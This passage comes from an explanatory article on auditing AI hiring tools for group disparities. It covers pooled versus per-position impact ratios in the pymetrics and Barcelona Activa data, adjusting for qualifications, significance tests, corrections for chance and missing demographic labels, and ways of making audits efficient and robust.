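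|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Every pooled ratio is above four-fifths, in line with an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers. But Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications (39,986) to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of these applications would have been recommended. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

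Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 17% of 48 computing and mathematical positions but 3% of 64 sales positions. Pooling positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation whose pooled ratio fell below 0.8, to 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and no more than 12 of its positions were tested for any group.

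When the researchers grouped applicants by sex alone, the models had adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. With race and sex combined, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. These figures are not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because each group is now compared with the combination of race and sex that has the highest selection rate, and that rate tends to be higher than the highest rate for any single race.

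Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses an imaginary tool to show how pooled and separate results can differ. The tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the gaps cancel when the jobs are pooled. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that they found roughly this pattern.

Based on the published figures, cancellation is probably only part of the explanation. Black applicants' average ratio across positions was 0.84, not far below the pooled 0.90. Some of that difference arises because the ratio for each position compares Black applicants with the group that had the highest selection rate there, which is also why White applicants average 0.96 and not 1. Strong reversals also seem rare, since only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants. The pooled ratio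 mainly hides variation between positions, many of which can fall below the four-fifths threshold even though an average of 0.84 or 0.90 passes it.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. They note that New York City's example calculation for Local Law 144 appears to merge positions and employers. Separate measurement fits the measurement's purpose because applicants compete for a particular position, and an employer can change the model it uses for that position.

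### Repeated rejection by the same vendor

Separate results for each position don't show whether the same people keep being rejected. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of those who applied to four positions received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than they would be if decisions for different positions were independent. A few models served more than one employer, but the excess also appeared among applicants whom different models had assessed.

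For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison doesn't establish that the vendor caused the repeated rejections. The economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ways that many employers may care about, so some would be rejected repeatedly even by unrelated employers. A more direct reason to suspect the vendor, pymetrics, is that it reused the same game results for up to 330 days. In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant.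 People who apply to only a few similar positions can still be rejected for all of them.

### What the pymetrics data leave open

The data contain no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance. The researchers therefore can't tell whether equally suitable applicants of different races had different chances, or whether a model with less adverse impact would have served the employers equally well. Bana told Smith that the study has no causal evidence. She guesses that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race, and notes that the models learn from existing workforces that probably aren't very diverse.

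It is also unclear how much of the adverse impact falls under American law, because only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The data also do not show whether another vendor's software, such as a résumé screener, would produce similar gaps. Fortune (2026) reported that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

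### The audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell reached a similar conclusion about pooled figures at Barcelona Activa. Women's overall hiring rate there was about 0.93 times men's, but their shortlisting rate was much lower than men's in some kinds of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
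| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Some sectors had gaps in opposite directions. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates the agency matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those it shortlisted, so their shortlisting rate was less than half of men's. In healthcare, women's share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, so men's rate was about 0.78 times women's. Pooling these sectors would partly cancel the two gaps, even though the selection-rate ratio in each sector is below four-fifths.

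Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the overall hiring figures would miss all this and declare the system fair. That is true, but only partly because of pooling. The overall figures also describe hiring, while the detailed ones describe shortlisting. Women trailed in the agency's overall shortlisting rates too, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor could have found a gap in pooled data by looking at shortlisting.

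Pooling years can also hide changes. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed between 2017 and 2022, so a single figure for all five years would not describe the start or the end of the period. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, and lower rates tend to shrink a difference in percentage points. But if there were roughly equal numbers of men and women, women's rate would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.87 times men's, so the gap would have narrowed as a ratio too.

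The audit also found larger gaps for some other groups, though the evidence for these is weaker. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men, but only 285 records were for non-binary candidates. It shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, 5.8% of those from other EU countries and 6.5% of those from outside the EU. The audit did not adjust these rates for language skills. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, women's rate was 0.77 times men's, the widest gap between the sexes at any age. The ratios for the younger bands, from youngest to oldest, were 0.94, 0.87 and 0.93, so the gap did not grow steadily with age, although Galdón-Clavell describes it as growing.

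Each table adjusts for only one variable, so a gap in it may reflect another. The agency shortlisted people with higher education at rates 40–42% below those of high school graduates, and women were a majority in several of the higher education categories. Part of the gap in mid-salary jobs could therefore reflect education, as the gap at Berkeley reflected the departments people applied to. Men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.9% is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many records from a group with a higher shortlisting rate, presumably those with no recorded salary.

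An auditor can't resolve these questions without data on candidates' skills and experience, which the agency's records lack. The agency's search platform also lets its analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of their search terms, so nobody can check how often they did this.

### Which qualifications to hold constant

An auditor with better data would face the harder question of which differences between applicants to adjust for. Conditional demographic parity requires groups to have equal selection rates among people who are alike in chosen respects. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) connects this idea to EU non-discrimination law and illustrates it with the Berkeley departments. An auditor of hiring could adjust for the position, a test score, a degree or years of experience, and each choice can give a different result.

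The case for adjusting for qualifications is that some jobs require skills that are more common in some groups than in others. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) cite lifting ability for firefighters and coding ability for engineers who write safety-critical software. They would excuse the part of a gap that comes from such critical qualifications, but not a part that comes from reference letters or zip codes. American law makes a similar allowance when an employer proves business necessity. When Dutta and colleagues instead trained a model to make decisions independent of group, the model gave much less weight to a critical qualification that was correlated with group.

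Adjusting for a qualification can also reveal a gap. In another of their examples, a company shows an advertisement for engineers only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. If half of each sex has strong skills, half of the men and half of the women see it, so *M* is 0. Among people with the same skill level, *M* is 1 bit, because sex alone determines who sees the advertisement.

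However, adjusting for enough variables makes any algorithm look fair. A pymetrics model always gives the same recommendation for the same game results, so race makes no difference among people with identical results. Conditional *M* is therefore zero for every such model, including those with adverse impact. Adjusting for game results assumes that they are a legitimate basis for choosing people, which is the point in dispute.

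Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create a gap. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women can do a job, and a work trial lets the employer identify and hire exactly those people. An older written test favors men. All 50 capable men pass it, as do 25 other men, but only 25 women pass, all of them capable. Among those who passed, the employer hires 67% of the men and 100% of the women. Among those who failed, it hires none of the men and 33% of the women. Conditional on the test result, *M* is 0.123 bits, which looks like a strong preference for women, although the employer considered only ability.

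Dutta and colleagues proved that no measure calculated from observed data alone can meet all six conditions they think a measure of unexcused disparity should satisfy. One condition is that the measure be zero when group has no causal influence on the decision. Conditional *M* violates this condition in the written test example. Their preferred measure meets all six, but it requires a model of what causes what, which an auditor will rarely know with confidence.

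### Qualifications that carry past discrimination

The most serious objection to adjusting is that an apparent qualification may itself result from discrimination. Fabris and colleagues note that supervisors may underrate women and Black employees because of stereotypes, harassment may drive people out of jobs and shorten their recorded tenure, and caring for relatives leaves more women than men with career gaps.

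Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a management job, and 60 of each could do it well. Past managers gave good ratings to all 60 capable men but only 30 of the capable women. The employer hires half of the people with good ratings, which is 30 men and 15 women. The impact ratio is 0.5, but conditional *M* given the ratings is 0. Among people who could do the job well, the employer hires 50% of the men and 25% of the women.

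Ignoring qualifications would not solve the problem, because some differences in ability are real, including some caused by past discrimination. Knowing how a gap arose doesn't help much either. *Fair Enough* argues that finding that the whole gap at Berkeley runs through applicants' choice of department rules out direct discrimination but leaves the wider question of discrimination open. A sensible auditor would report the gap before and after each adjustment and ask the employer to show that the qualification matters for the job. Ratings from biased managers should fail that check if the auditor can compare them with later performance measured by someone else.

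Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates across groups among people who merit selection. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among those who don't. If merit is yes or no, equalized odds is the same as conditional parity with merit as the only conditioning variable. In practice, conditional parity usually adjusts for things an employer knows when it decides, such as a degree, while equal opportunity needs a judgment of who would have done well.

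An advantage of equal opportunity is that an employer can't satisfy it by adjusting for irrelevant requirements. In the management example, the selection rates are 50% and 25% when merit means actual ability, but 50% for both sexes when the auditor uses the managers' ratings as the record of merit. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the Berkeley data contain no measure of qualification, so even equal admission rates within a department might be a sign of discrimination.

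Records of merit are also incomplete, because employers never learn how most rejected applicants would have performed. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied who gets first interviews for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. A model that learned from past hiring and selected the applicants it predicted were most likely to be hired would have cut the Black or Hispanic share of interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%. A model that also favored applicants about whom its predictions were uncertain would have raised that share to 24.3%.

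Li and colleagues estimated that the company would hire 32% of the candidates chosen by the first model and 27% of those chosen by the second, compared with 10% of those chosen by its recruiters. Two models can therefore both improve greatly on the recruiters and still choose very different people. The main measure of success was the company's own hiring decisions, which could also be biased, although the researchers found some supporting evidence in job performance ratings for a small group of hires.

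### Comparing a model with past decisions

Another approach asks whether a model makes matters worse than the decisions it learned from. Mutual Information Amplification, one of the measures Fabris and colleagues describe, subtracts the *M* between group and the recorded outcomes from the *M* between group and the model's predictions:

Amplification = *M*(prediction; group) − *M*(past decision; group)

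Suppose an employer used to select 30% of men and 20% of women, from equal numbers of applicants, which gives an *M* of 0.0097 bits. These are the results for five models that could replace its recruiters:

| Model's selection rates (men, women) | Impact ratio | *M* | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, 15% | 0.43 | 0.039 | +0.030 |
| 30%, 20% | 0.67 | 0.0097 | 0 |
| 20%, 30% | 0.67 | 0.0097 | 0 |
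| 25%, 25% | 1 | 0 | −0.0097 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.67 | 0.029 | +0.019 |

The measure detects the model that widens the gap, and a developer can calculate it without deciding who was qualified. But a score of zero means only that the model's decisions reveal no more about a candidate's group than the past decisions did. If those past decisions were discriminatory, a model that copies them perfectly scores zero, and so does one that reverses the advantage.

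*M* depends on how many people a model selects, so the model that selects 60% of men and 40% of women gets a positive score even though its impact ratio is the same as before. A screening model that passes most applicants could therefore seem to amplify a gap merely because the past decisions were final hires, which are much rarer. To avoid this, a developer can compare the model with past decisions at the same stage and with the same number of people selected.

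Pooling can also hide amplification. Suppose an employer used to select 40% of men and 40% of women for both driving and reception jobs. Its new model selects at the earlier rates of 60% and 20%, favoring men for driving and women for reception. The pooled amplification is 0, but the amplification within each job is 0.125 bits.

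## Sampling error, small groups and missing demographic data

Comparing applicants position by position leaves fewer people in each comparison, which makes large gaps more likely to arise by chance. Even an employer that hired at random would rarely hire men and women at exactly the same rate. Before attributing a gap to the hiring process, an auditor has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

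### Significance tests for two selection rates

The standard test for large samples, the two-proportion z-test, divides the gap between two selection rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of selection, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. By convention, the gap between the selection rates is statistically significant when *z* is outside that range.

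Tool A selects 60% and 45% of two groups, and tool B selects 10% and 7%. The results depend heavily on how many people apply:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| *z* with 100 applicants per group | 2.12 | 0.76 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.57 to 0.98 | 0.28 to 1.77 |
| *z* with 1,000 applicants per group | 6.72 | 2.41 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.52 to 0.94 |

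With 100 applicants per group, tool B has the lower ratio, but only tool A's gap is significant. Tool B selected only 17 applicants across both groups. At the same selection rates, *z* would reach 1.96 with about 664 applicants per group. Even then, an auditor would have only a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, because the observed rates would vary around the true ones. An 80% chance would require about 1,360 applicants per group.

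A non-significant result doesn't show that a tool treats the groups alike. With 100 applicants per group, tool B's results are compatible with the second group's chance of selection being less than a third of the first group's or nearly twice as high. With 1,000 applicants per group, both tools' intervals exclude 1 but include 0.8, so the auditor could be confident that each tool has a gap and still not know whether its true ratio is below four-fifths.

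The z-test relies on an approximation that fails when numbers are small. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes. The federal agencies give the example of an employer that hired 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. There are 27,405 ways to choose four people from these 30 applicants. Of these, 4,845 include no women and 11,400 include one, so random hiring would select at most one woman 59% of the time. This supports the agencies' view that the impact ratio of 0.67 meant little.

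Suppose instead that 10 men and 10 women apply and the employer hires five men. If hiring were random, the chance of hiring no women would be 1.6% by Fisher's test, but 0.5% by the z-test (*z* = 2.58). If one of the five hires had been a woman, the exact probability of hiring at most one woman would have been 15%, so with numbers this small, a shortfall of women can look significant only if none are hired.

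According to OFCCP's *Employee Selection Procedures*, last updated in 2019, the office applied the z-test to pools of 30 or more people, with a threshold of 2.0, and Fisher's test to smaller pools, with a probability threshold of 0.025. It generally didn't pursue cases with a selection-rate ratio below four-fifths unless the gap was also statistically and practically significant.

In very large samples, even a small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant. If 500,000 people from each group apply, selection rates of 50% and 49.7% give *z* = 3.0, although the impact ratio is 0.994. An auditor can judge the size of such a gap by the shortfall, the number of extra people from the group that the employer would have selected at the overall rate. DCI Consulting's *Minuscule Shortfalls* discusses an employer that selected one of ten women when the overall rate implied two,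 a shortfall of one. In the large example the shortfall is 750 people, or 0.15% of the group's 500,000 applicants. Tobia, in *Disparate Statistics*, notes that federal appeals courts disagree about whether small impacts are legally insignificant. An auditor can avoid deciding that question by reporting the size of the gap, an interval around it and the number of people affected.

### Testing a whole table with mutual information

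For a table with several groups or jobs, mutual information (*M*) leads directly to a test. Multiplying it by the number of people, *N*, and a constant gives the likelihood-ratio statistic:

*G* = 2*N* ln 2 × *M*

The factor ln 2 converts bits to natural-logarithm units. If outcomes are independent of group, *G* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (groups − 1)(outcomes − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of this distribution equals its degrees of freedom, and *G* exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time with one degree of freedom, 5.99 with two and 16.92 with nine.

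With 100 applicants per group, *G* is 4.53 for tool A and 0.58 for tool B, almost exactly the squares of their *z* values. For the invented employer's 100 hires, *G* is 39.6, far above the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom.

The test is particularly useful for combined groups. In the earlier example of four subgroups of 100 applicants, the employer selected Black women least often. *G* is 1.0 for both sex alone and race alone, below the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. For the four subgroups it is 11.1, above the threshold of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom.

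### Why random hiring looks segregated

*M*, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and the dissimilarity index (*D*) can't be negative. If chance places a few extra women in one job and a few extra men in another, both deviations raise each index rather than cancelling out. The average over many random placements is therefore above zero.

For *M*, the average excess is approximately

(groups − 1)(outcomes − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) bits

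This is the average of the chi-square distribution divided by 2*N* ln 2. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the same formula, in natural units, from the known bias of estimated entropies. Suppose an employer hires equal numbers of men and women and assigns each person to one of ten jobs at random, with every job equally likely:

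| Hires | Average *M* and JSD | Average *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.065 bits | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.00065 bits | 0.02 |

With 100 hires, the employer looks about as segregated as a company whose jobs are split 65/35 between the sexes. Increasing the number of hires tenfold cuts the excess in *M* to a tenth, but the excess in *D* only to about a third. On either index, a small employer can therefore appear more segregated than a large one when it is actually less so.

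The effect is worst when a group is tiny. In *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation*, Allen, Burgess and colleagues (2014) calculate *D* for 20 people, two of them from a minority, assigned at random to four units. *D* averages 0.56 because two people can't be spread evenly over four units.

Weighting the groups equally helps when comparing employers, but it makes JSD more vulnerable to this problem. If the employer in the table hired 90 men and 10 women and placed them at random, the equal-weight JSD would average more than 0.2 bits, because the erratic distribution of the ten women would count for half of the result. *M* would be inflated much less because women would have only a tenth of the weight.

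Conditional *M*, which averages *M* within positions, accumulates an excess from every position. If 10,000 people apply for 500 positions, 20 to each, the formula gives an excess of about 0.036 bits for two groups and two outcomes. That is nearly four times the *M* of 0.0097 bits for an employer that hires 30% of men and 20% of women. For Berkeley's six largest departments, which had 4,526 applicants, chance would account for about 0.001 of the 0.003 bits of conditional *M*.

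### Correcting for chance

Suppose an employer hires 50 men and 50 women for ten jobs, giving an *M* of 0.12 bits and a *D* of 0.36. *M* is as high as at a company with a 70/30 split in each job, but *G* is 16.6, just below the threshold of 16.92 for nine degrees of freedom. Several methods allow for chance, and they address slightly different questions.

Subtracting the expected excess of 0.065 bits from 0.12 bits gives a corrected *M* of 0.055 bits. The corrected value can be negative for some samples. An auditor who averages results over many employers should keep the negative values, because setting them to zero would bring back part of the excess.

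Bâ tested this correction on simulated insurance data with three age groups and four levels of claim. The true *M* was 0.0097 natural units, and the expected excess with 100 people was about 0.03, roughly three times the true value. The corrected estimates were centered near the true value. Bâ recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 and considers it optional for samples of 500 or more, but skipping it is risky for larger tables. With two sexes, 200 job titles and 500 hires, the formula gives an excess of 0.29 bits, equal to the invented employer's entire *M*. The formula is also less accurate when most cells contain only one or two people.

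Bâ also warns that uncorrected *M* leads people to find dependence too often. This is true if they treat any positive *M* as evidence of dependence, but not if they use the *G* test, whose thresholds already allow for the excess. Bâ's derivation shows that subtracting the excess from *G* requires lowering the threshold by the same amount, so the test result doesn't change.

**Shuffling group labels.** This method works for any index and doesn't need the chi-square approximation:

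1. Calculate the index for the actual hires.
2. Keep everyone's job the same, but shuffle the labels "man" and "woman" among the 100 people.
3. Recalculate the index, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Find the share of shuffles in which the index is at least as high as the actual one. This is the probability of so high a value under random placement.

The average over the shuffles also estimates the excess due to chance. For conditional *M*, the auditor shuffles labels only among people who applied for the same position. Fisher's exact test applies the same idea to two groups and two outcomes, where the auditor can count every shuffle instead of sampling.

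**Bootstrap intervals.** The bootstrap estimates how precisely the data measure a gap, whereas shuffling shows what would happen if there were no real gap. The analyst draws 100 people from the 100 hires, putting each person back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the gap, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a rough interval.

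For *M* and *D*, this interval tends to be too high because the original sample already contains chance differences between groups, and each redraw adds more. Analysts can use the average increase over the redraws to estimate the bias, then subtract it. If *M* is 0.12 bits in the data and averages 0.18 bits over the redraws, the corrected estimate is 0.12 − (0.18 − 0.12) = 0.06 bits.

Allen and colleagues found that this correction doesn't work well for *D* when units are small and there is little real segregation. The bias is largest when the true *D* is near zero, but the redraws start from the inflated value, so they underestimate the bias. They developed a correction that works better, which adjusts each unit's gap according to how large the gap is relative to its sampling error. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) adds that an estimate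 of the bias is noisy, so subtracting it adds noise to the result. Subtracting Bâ's fixed amount does not. If the data contain no women in a job, the bootstrap redraws won't either, so the bootstrap's intervals are too narrow for the rarest outcomes.

**Measuring from random allocation.** Carrington and Troske (1997), in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*, changed the zero point of two popular indices. Their versions are zero if the mix of groups is as uneven as random allocation would make it on average:

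Corrected index = (observed index − average under random allocation) / (1 − average under random allocation)

To find the random average, the analyst keeps each unit's size fixed and repeatedly assigns people to groups at random, using the overall group shares. If *D* averages 0.24 across these assignments, the employer's corrected *D* is (0.36 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24), or 0.16. A negative value means the groups are more evenly spread than would be expected by chance.

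D'Haultfœuille, Girard and Rathelot (2021) point out in *segregsmall* that this corrected figure generally differs from the segregation in the underlying probabilities, and is guaranteed to match it only if there is no segregation or complete segregation. Their software can estimate the underlying segregation directly, either by assuming a shape for the distribution of probabilities across units or by reporting a range of possible values. The range is often the safer choice for units of fewer than ten people. Both methods assume that each person's allocation is independent of the others', which fails if a manager who has just hired a man deliberately looks for a woman next.

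Whether to correct the index for chance depends on the purpose. If a company randomly assigns equal numbers of men and women to two-person teams, about half the teams will have only one sex, and *D* will be about 0.5. The corrected index will be close to zero. That is the right result for judging the company's assignment process, but a woman who wants a female teammate and doesn't have one is just as isolated when teams are assigned at random.

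### Many positions and many groups

An auditor who tests 1,000 positions with no real gaps can expect about 50 significant results at the 5% level. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits such false alarms. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th smallest with a limit of 0.05 × *k* / (number of tests), and finds the largest p-value that is within its limit. The auditor then flags every position whose p-value is no larger than that one.

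Suppose five positions have probabilities of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, and limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags the first three, whereas testing each separately at 5% would flag four. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flags will be false alarms. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that this correction lowered the share of positions with adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants.

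The corrected count is better for describing a vendor's whole portfolio. It is less suitable for concluding that any single position has no gap, because the stricter limits also miss more real gaps. An investigator who already has a complaint about one position has no reason to correct for hundreds of others.

Comparing several groups within one position creates a similar problem. Suppose five groups of 100 applicants all have a true selection rate of 50%. By chance, the highest observed rate will average about 56% and the lowest about 44%. Their ratio is 0.79, so a process with equal true rates will often fail the four-fifths rule. An ordinary z-test between the highest and lowest groups does not account for the auditor picking them after seeing the rates. Running the *G* test on all five groups together avoids this problem.

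Combining race and sex creates more and smaller groups. If an employer selects five of a subgroup's 10 applicants, a 95% interval for the subgroup's true selection rate runs from about 24% to 76%. Extra groups also inflate *M*. With 500 applicants and two outcomes, the expected excess is 0.001 bits for two sexes but 0.019 bits for 14 combinations of race and sex. Auditors should correct both values of *M* for this excess before concluding that race adds information beyond sex.

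Leaving out very small groups, as New York City's rules allow, avoids unreliable ratios but also hides results for the people a subgroup analysis is meant to protect. It seems better to publish these groups' counts with an interval, and to add data from later years' applicants for the same position until the interval is narrow enough to be useful.

### Missing demographic data

More applicants may not help if most of them don't report their race or sex. About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues didn't try to infer it and expect they undercounted adverse impact, partly because their 30-applicant minimum excluded some positions.

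If people's decision to report their demographic group is unrelated to selection, missing data only make the sample smaller. Otherwise, missing data can create or hide a gap. Suppose an employer selects 250 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, for an impact ratio of 0.8. The share who report their sex is 60% among selected men, rejected men and selected women, but only 40% among rejected women. The records then show that the employer selected 150 of 300 men and 120 of 240 women, which hides the gap because both rates are 50%.

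The employer selected 50% of the people who reported their sex but only 39% of those who didn't. Auditors should publish both the number of people with missing data and their selection rate. A difference between the two selection rates suggests that the missing data may be biasing the comparison between groups, although similar rates don't rule this out. Asking everyone about race and sex before screening begins prevents the outcome from influencing who answers.

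### Inferring race or sex

Some organizations guess missing demographic data from other information. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, uses surnames and locations to infer borrowers' race when it checks lenders (Mehrotra and Celis, *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, 2021). These guesses can be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

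Errors in demographic labels make groups' selection rates look more alike when the errors are unrelated to selection. Suppose an employer selects 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong, the labeled groups have selection rates of 55% and 45%. The impact ratio rises to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the mutual information *M* falls from 0.029 to 0.007 bits.

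An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this. The 55% must be three-quarters of the first group's true rate plus a quarter of the second's, and the 45% the reverse. Solving the two equations gives 60% and 40% again. However, the correction doubles the sampling error along with the observed gap, so matching the precision of correct labels takes about four times as many applicants.

The calculation fails if errors are related to selection. Suppose an employer rejects applicants with distinctively Black names more often than other Black applicants. A method that infers race from names will mostly identify the applicants with distinctive names, so it may exaggerate the gap for Black applicants as a whole. Comparing the inferred labels with self-reported race in separate samples of selected and rejected applicants would reveal this problem.

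Using inferred labels to choose candidates is riskier still. Mehrotra and Celis describe two groups, A and B, in which most members of A have higher scores, but some members of A are mislabeled as B. An employer that tries to choose equal numbers from each group will take the highest-scoring people labeled B, many of whom belong to A. Mehrotra and Celis's method uses each candidate's label, score and other information to estimate the probability that the candidate belongs to each group, then limits the expected number chosen from each group. They prove that the true numbers will probably be close to the target if the probabilities are accurate.

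### Auditing with few queries

Outside auditors of an AI system can often choose their own sample by submitting test cases, but each query costs money. If a system selects about half of each group, measuring the difference between two selection rates to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 4,800 random cases per group.

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of cases an auditor must submit by choosing informative ones. The auditor starts with a small sample that covers all groups, then trains two simpler models to imitate the system's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two gaps. The auditor then submits the cases on which the two models disagree most, retrains the models, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

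The method measures how much groups differ in how reliably the system scores correct examples above incorrect ones within each group, rather than how much their selection rates differ, so the auditor needs to know the right answers. The researchers tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, which estimated people's professions from their biographies. The method took 340 queries to reach an average error of 0.02, compared with 1,748 for random sampling within groups. On a hate-speech model that the researchers had deliberately biased, it took 144 queries to reach the same error, compared with 5,956 for random sampling within groups.

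The savings in queries are much smaller when less precision is enough. For an average error of 0.05 on the biographies, the method needed 148 queries and random sampling needed 212. The true gaps in that test were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.05 could hide them. The method's range is also only as reliable as the imitations, which may miss an unusual pattern in the real system.

### Combining several auditors' results

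Several auditors can also enlarge a sample by sharing results. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) have each auditor submit its own private cases and share only four counts: the number of cases from each of two groups, and the number in each group that received a positive decision.

Adding up the auditors' counts is much safer than averaging their gaps. Suppose one auditor finds that a system selects 60 of 100 men and both of the 2 women in its sample, a gap of 40 points in women's favor. Another finds that it selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 points in men's favor. The average gap is 10 points in women's favor, but the combined counts show that the system selected 60% of men and 41% of women. If the auditors' cases come from different jobs, the auditors should share separate counts for each job to avoid the problems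 of pooling.

Sharing counts also lets a dishonest auditor invent them. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, the true gap was −0.23. Two dishonest auditors could move the estimate into the range that counted as fair, and three could push it above zero.

Biswas and colleagues' defense divides the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries, which limits each auditor's influence, and compares each auditor's new counts with its earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps sampling from the same cases, so its rates vary only by chance. If a dishonest auditor keeps adjusting its counts to cancel out everyone else's, its results become inconsistent, and the other auditors give them less weight. Comparing auditors with their own past results avoids penalizing an honest one whose applicants are unusual.

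In tests with two language models, the defense reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average. Moderately and very unfair systems never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Nearly fair systems were harder to protect, because a small shift could reverse the verdict. The tests assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate with each other. An auditor could apparently also escape the check by inventing one set of rates and reporting it consistently from the start, although the fixed number of queries would limit the damage.

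## What audits of AI hiring systems measure and find

Auditors can look for gaps between groups in an AI hiring system in two ways. In an outcome audit, they compare the groups' selection rates in a pool of real or simulated applicants. In a paired-résumé test, they submit the same résumé under different names, or with a different stated group, and check whether the system's response changes. Researchers first used paired applications to study human employers, and many audits of language models now use the same design.

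### Changing a name or comparing selection rates

A paired test holds everything else on the résumé constant, so a consistent difference in the responses must come from the name or the stated group. It also needs fewer applications than a comparison of unrelated applicants. Suppose an auditor submits 500 résumés, each once with a typically White name and once with a typically Black name. The system selects 250 (50%) of the White versions and 235 (47%) of the Black versions. If these were 1,000 unrelated people, *z* would be only 0.95. But the system made the same decision on both versions of 465 résumés. Of the other 35, 25 succeeded only with the White name and 10 only with the Black name. Thirty-five tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time.

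Prasanna Tambe and colleagues found that impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*. The researchers therefore changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts.

A paired test that changes only the name on a résumé misses any disadvantage that comes from the rest of it. A system that rejects everyone with a career gap will treat a man's name and a woman's name the same, even if it rejects far more women than men. An outcome audit would detect the difference in rejection rates, but couldn't show whether the rule was justified. The pymetrics models, for example, scored applicants on their game results, so changing a name would not have changed the scores, although many positions had adverse impact.

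### How a small score gap becomes a large selection gap

Many audits measure the scores a model gives, but employers use scores to choose people. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, and men average 2 points more. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the employer takes the highest scorers, the impact ratio depends on how many it takes:

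| Share selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
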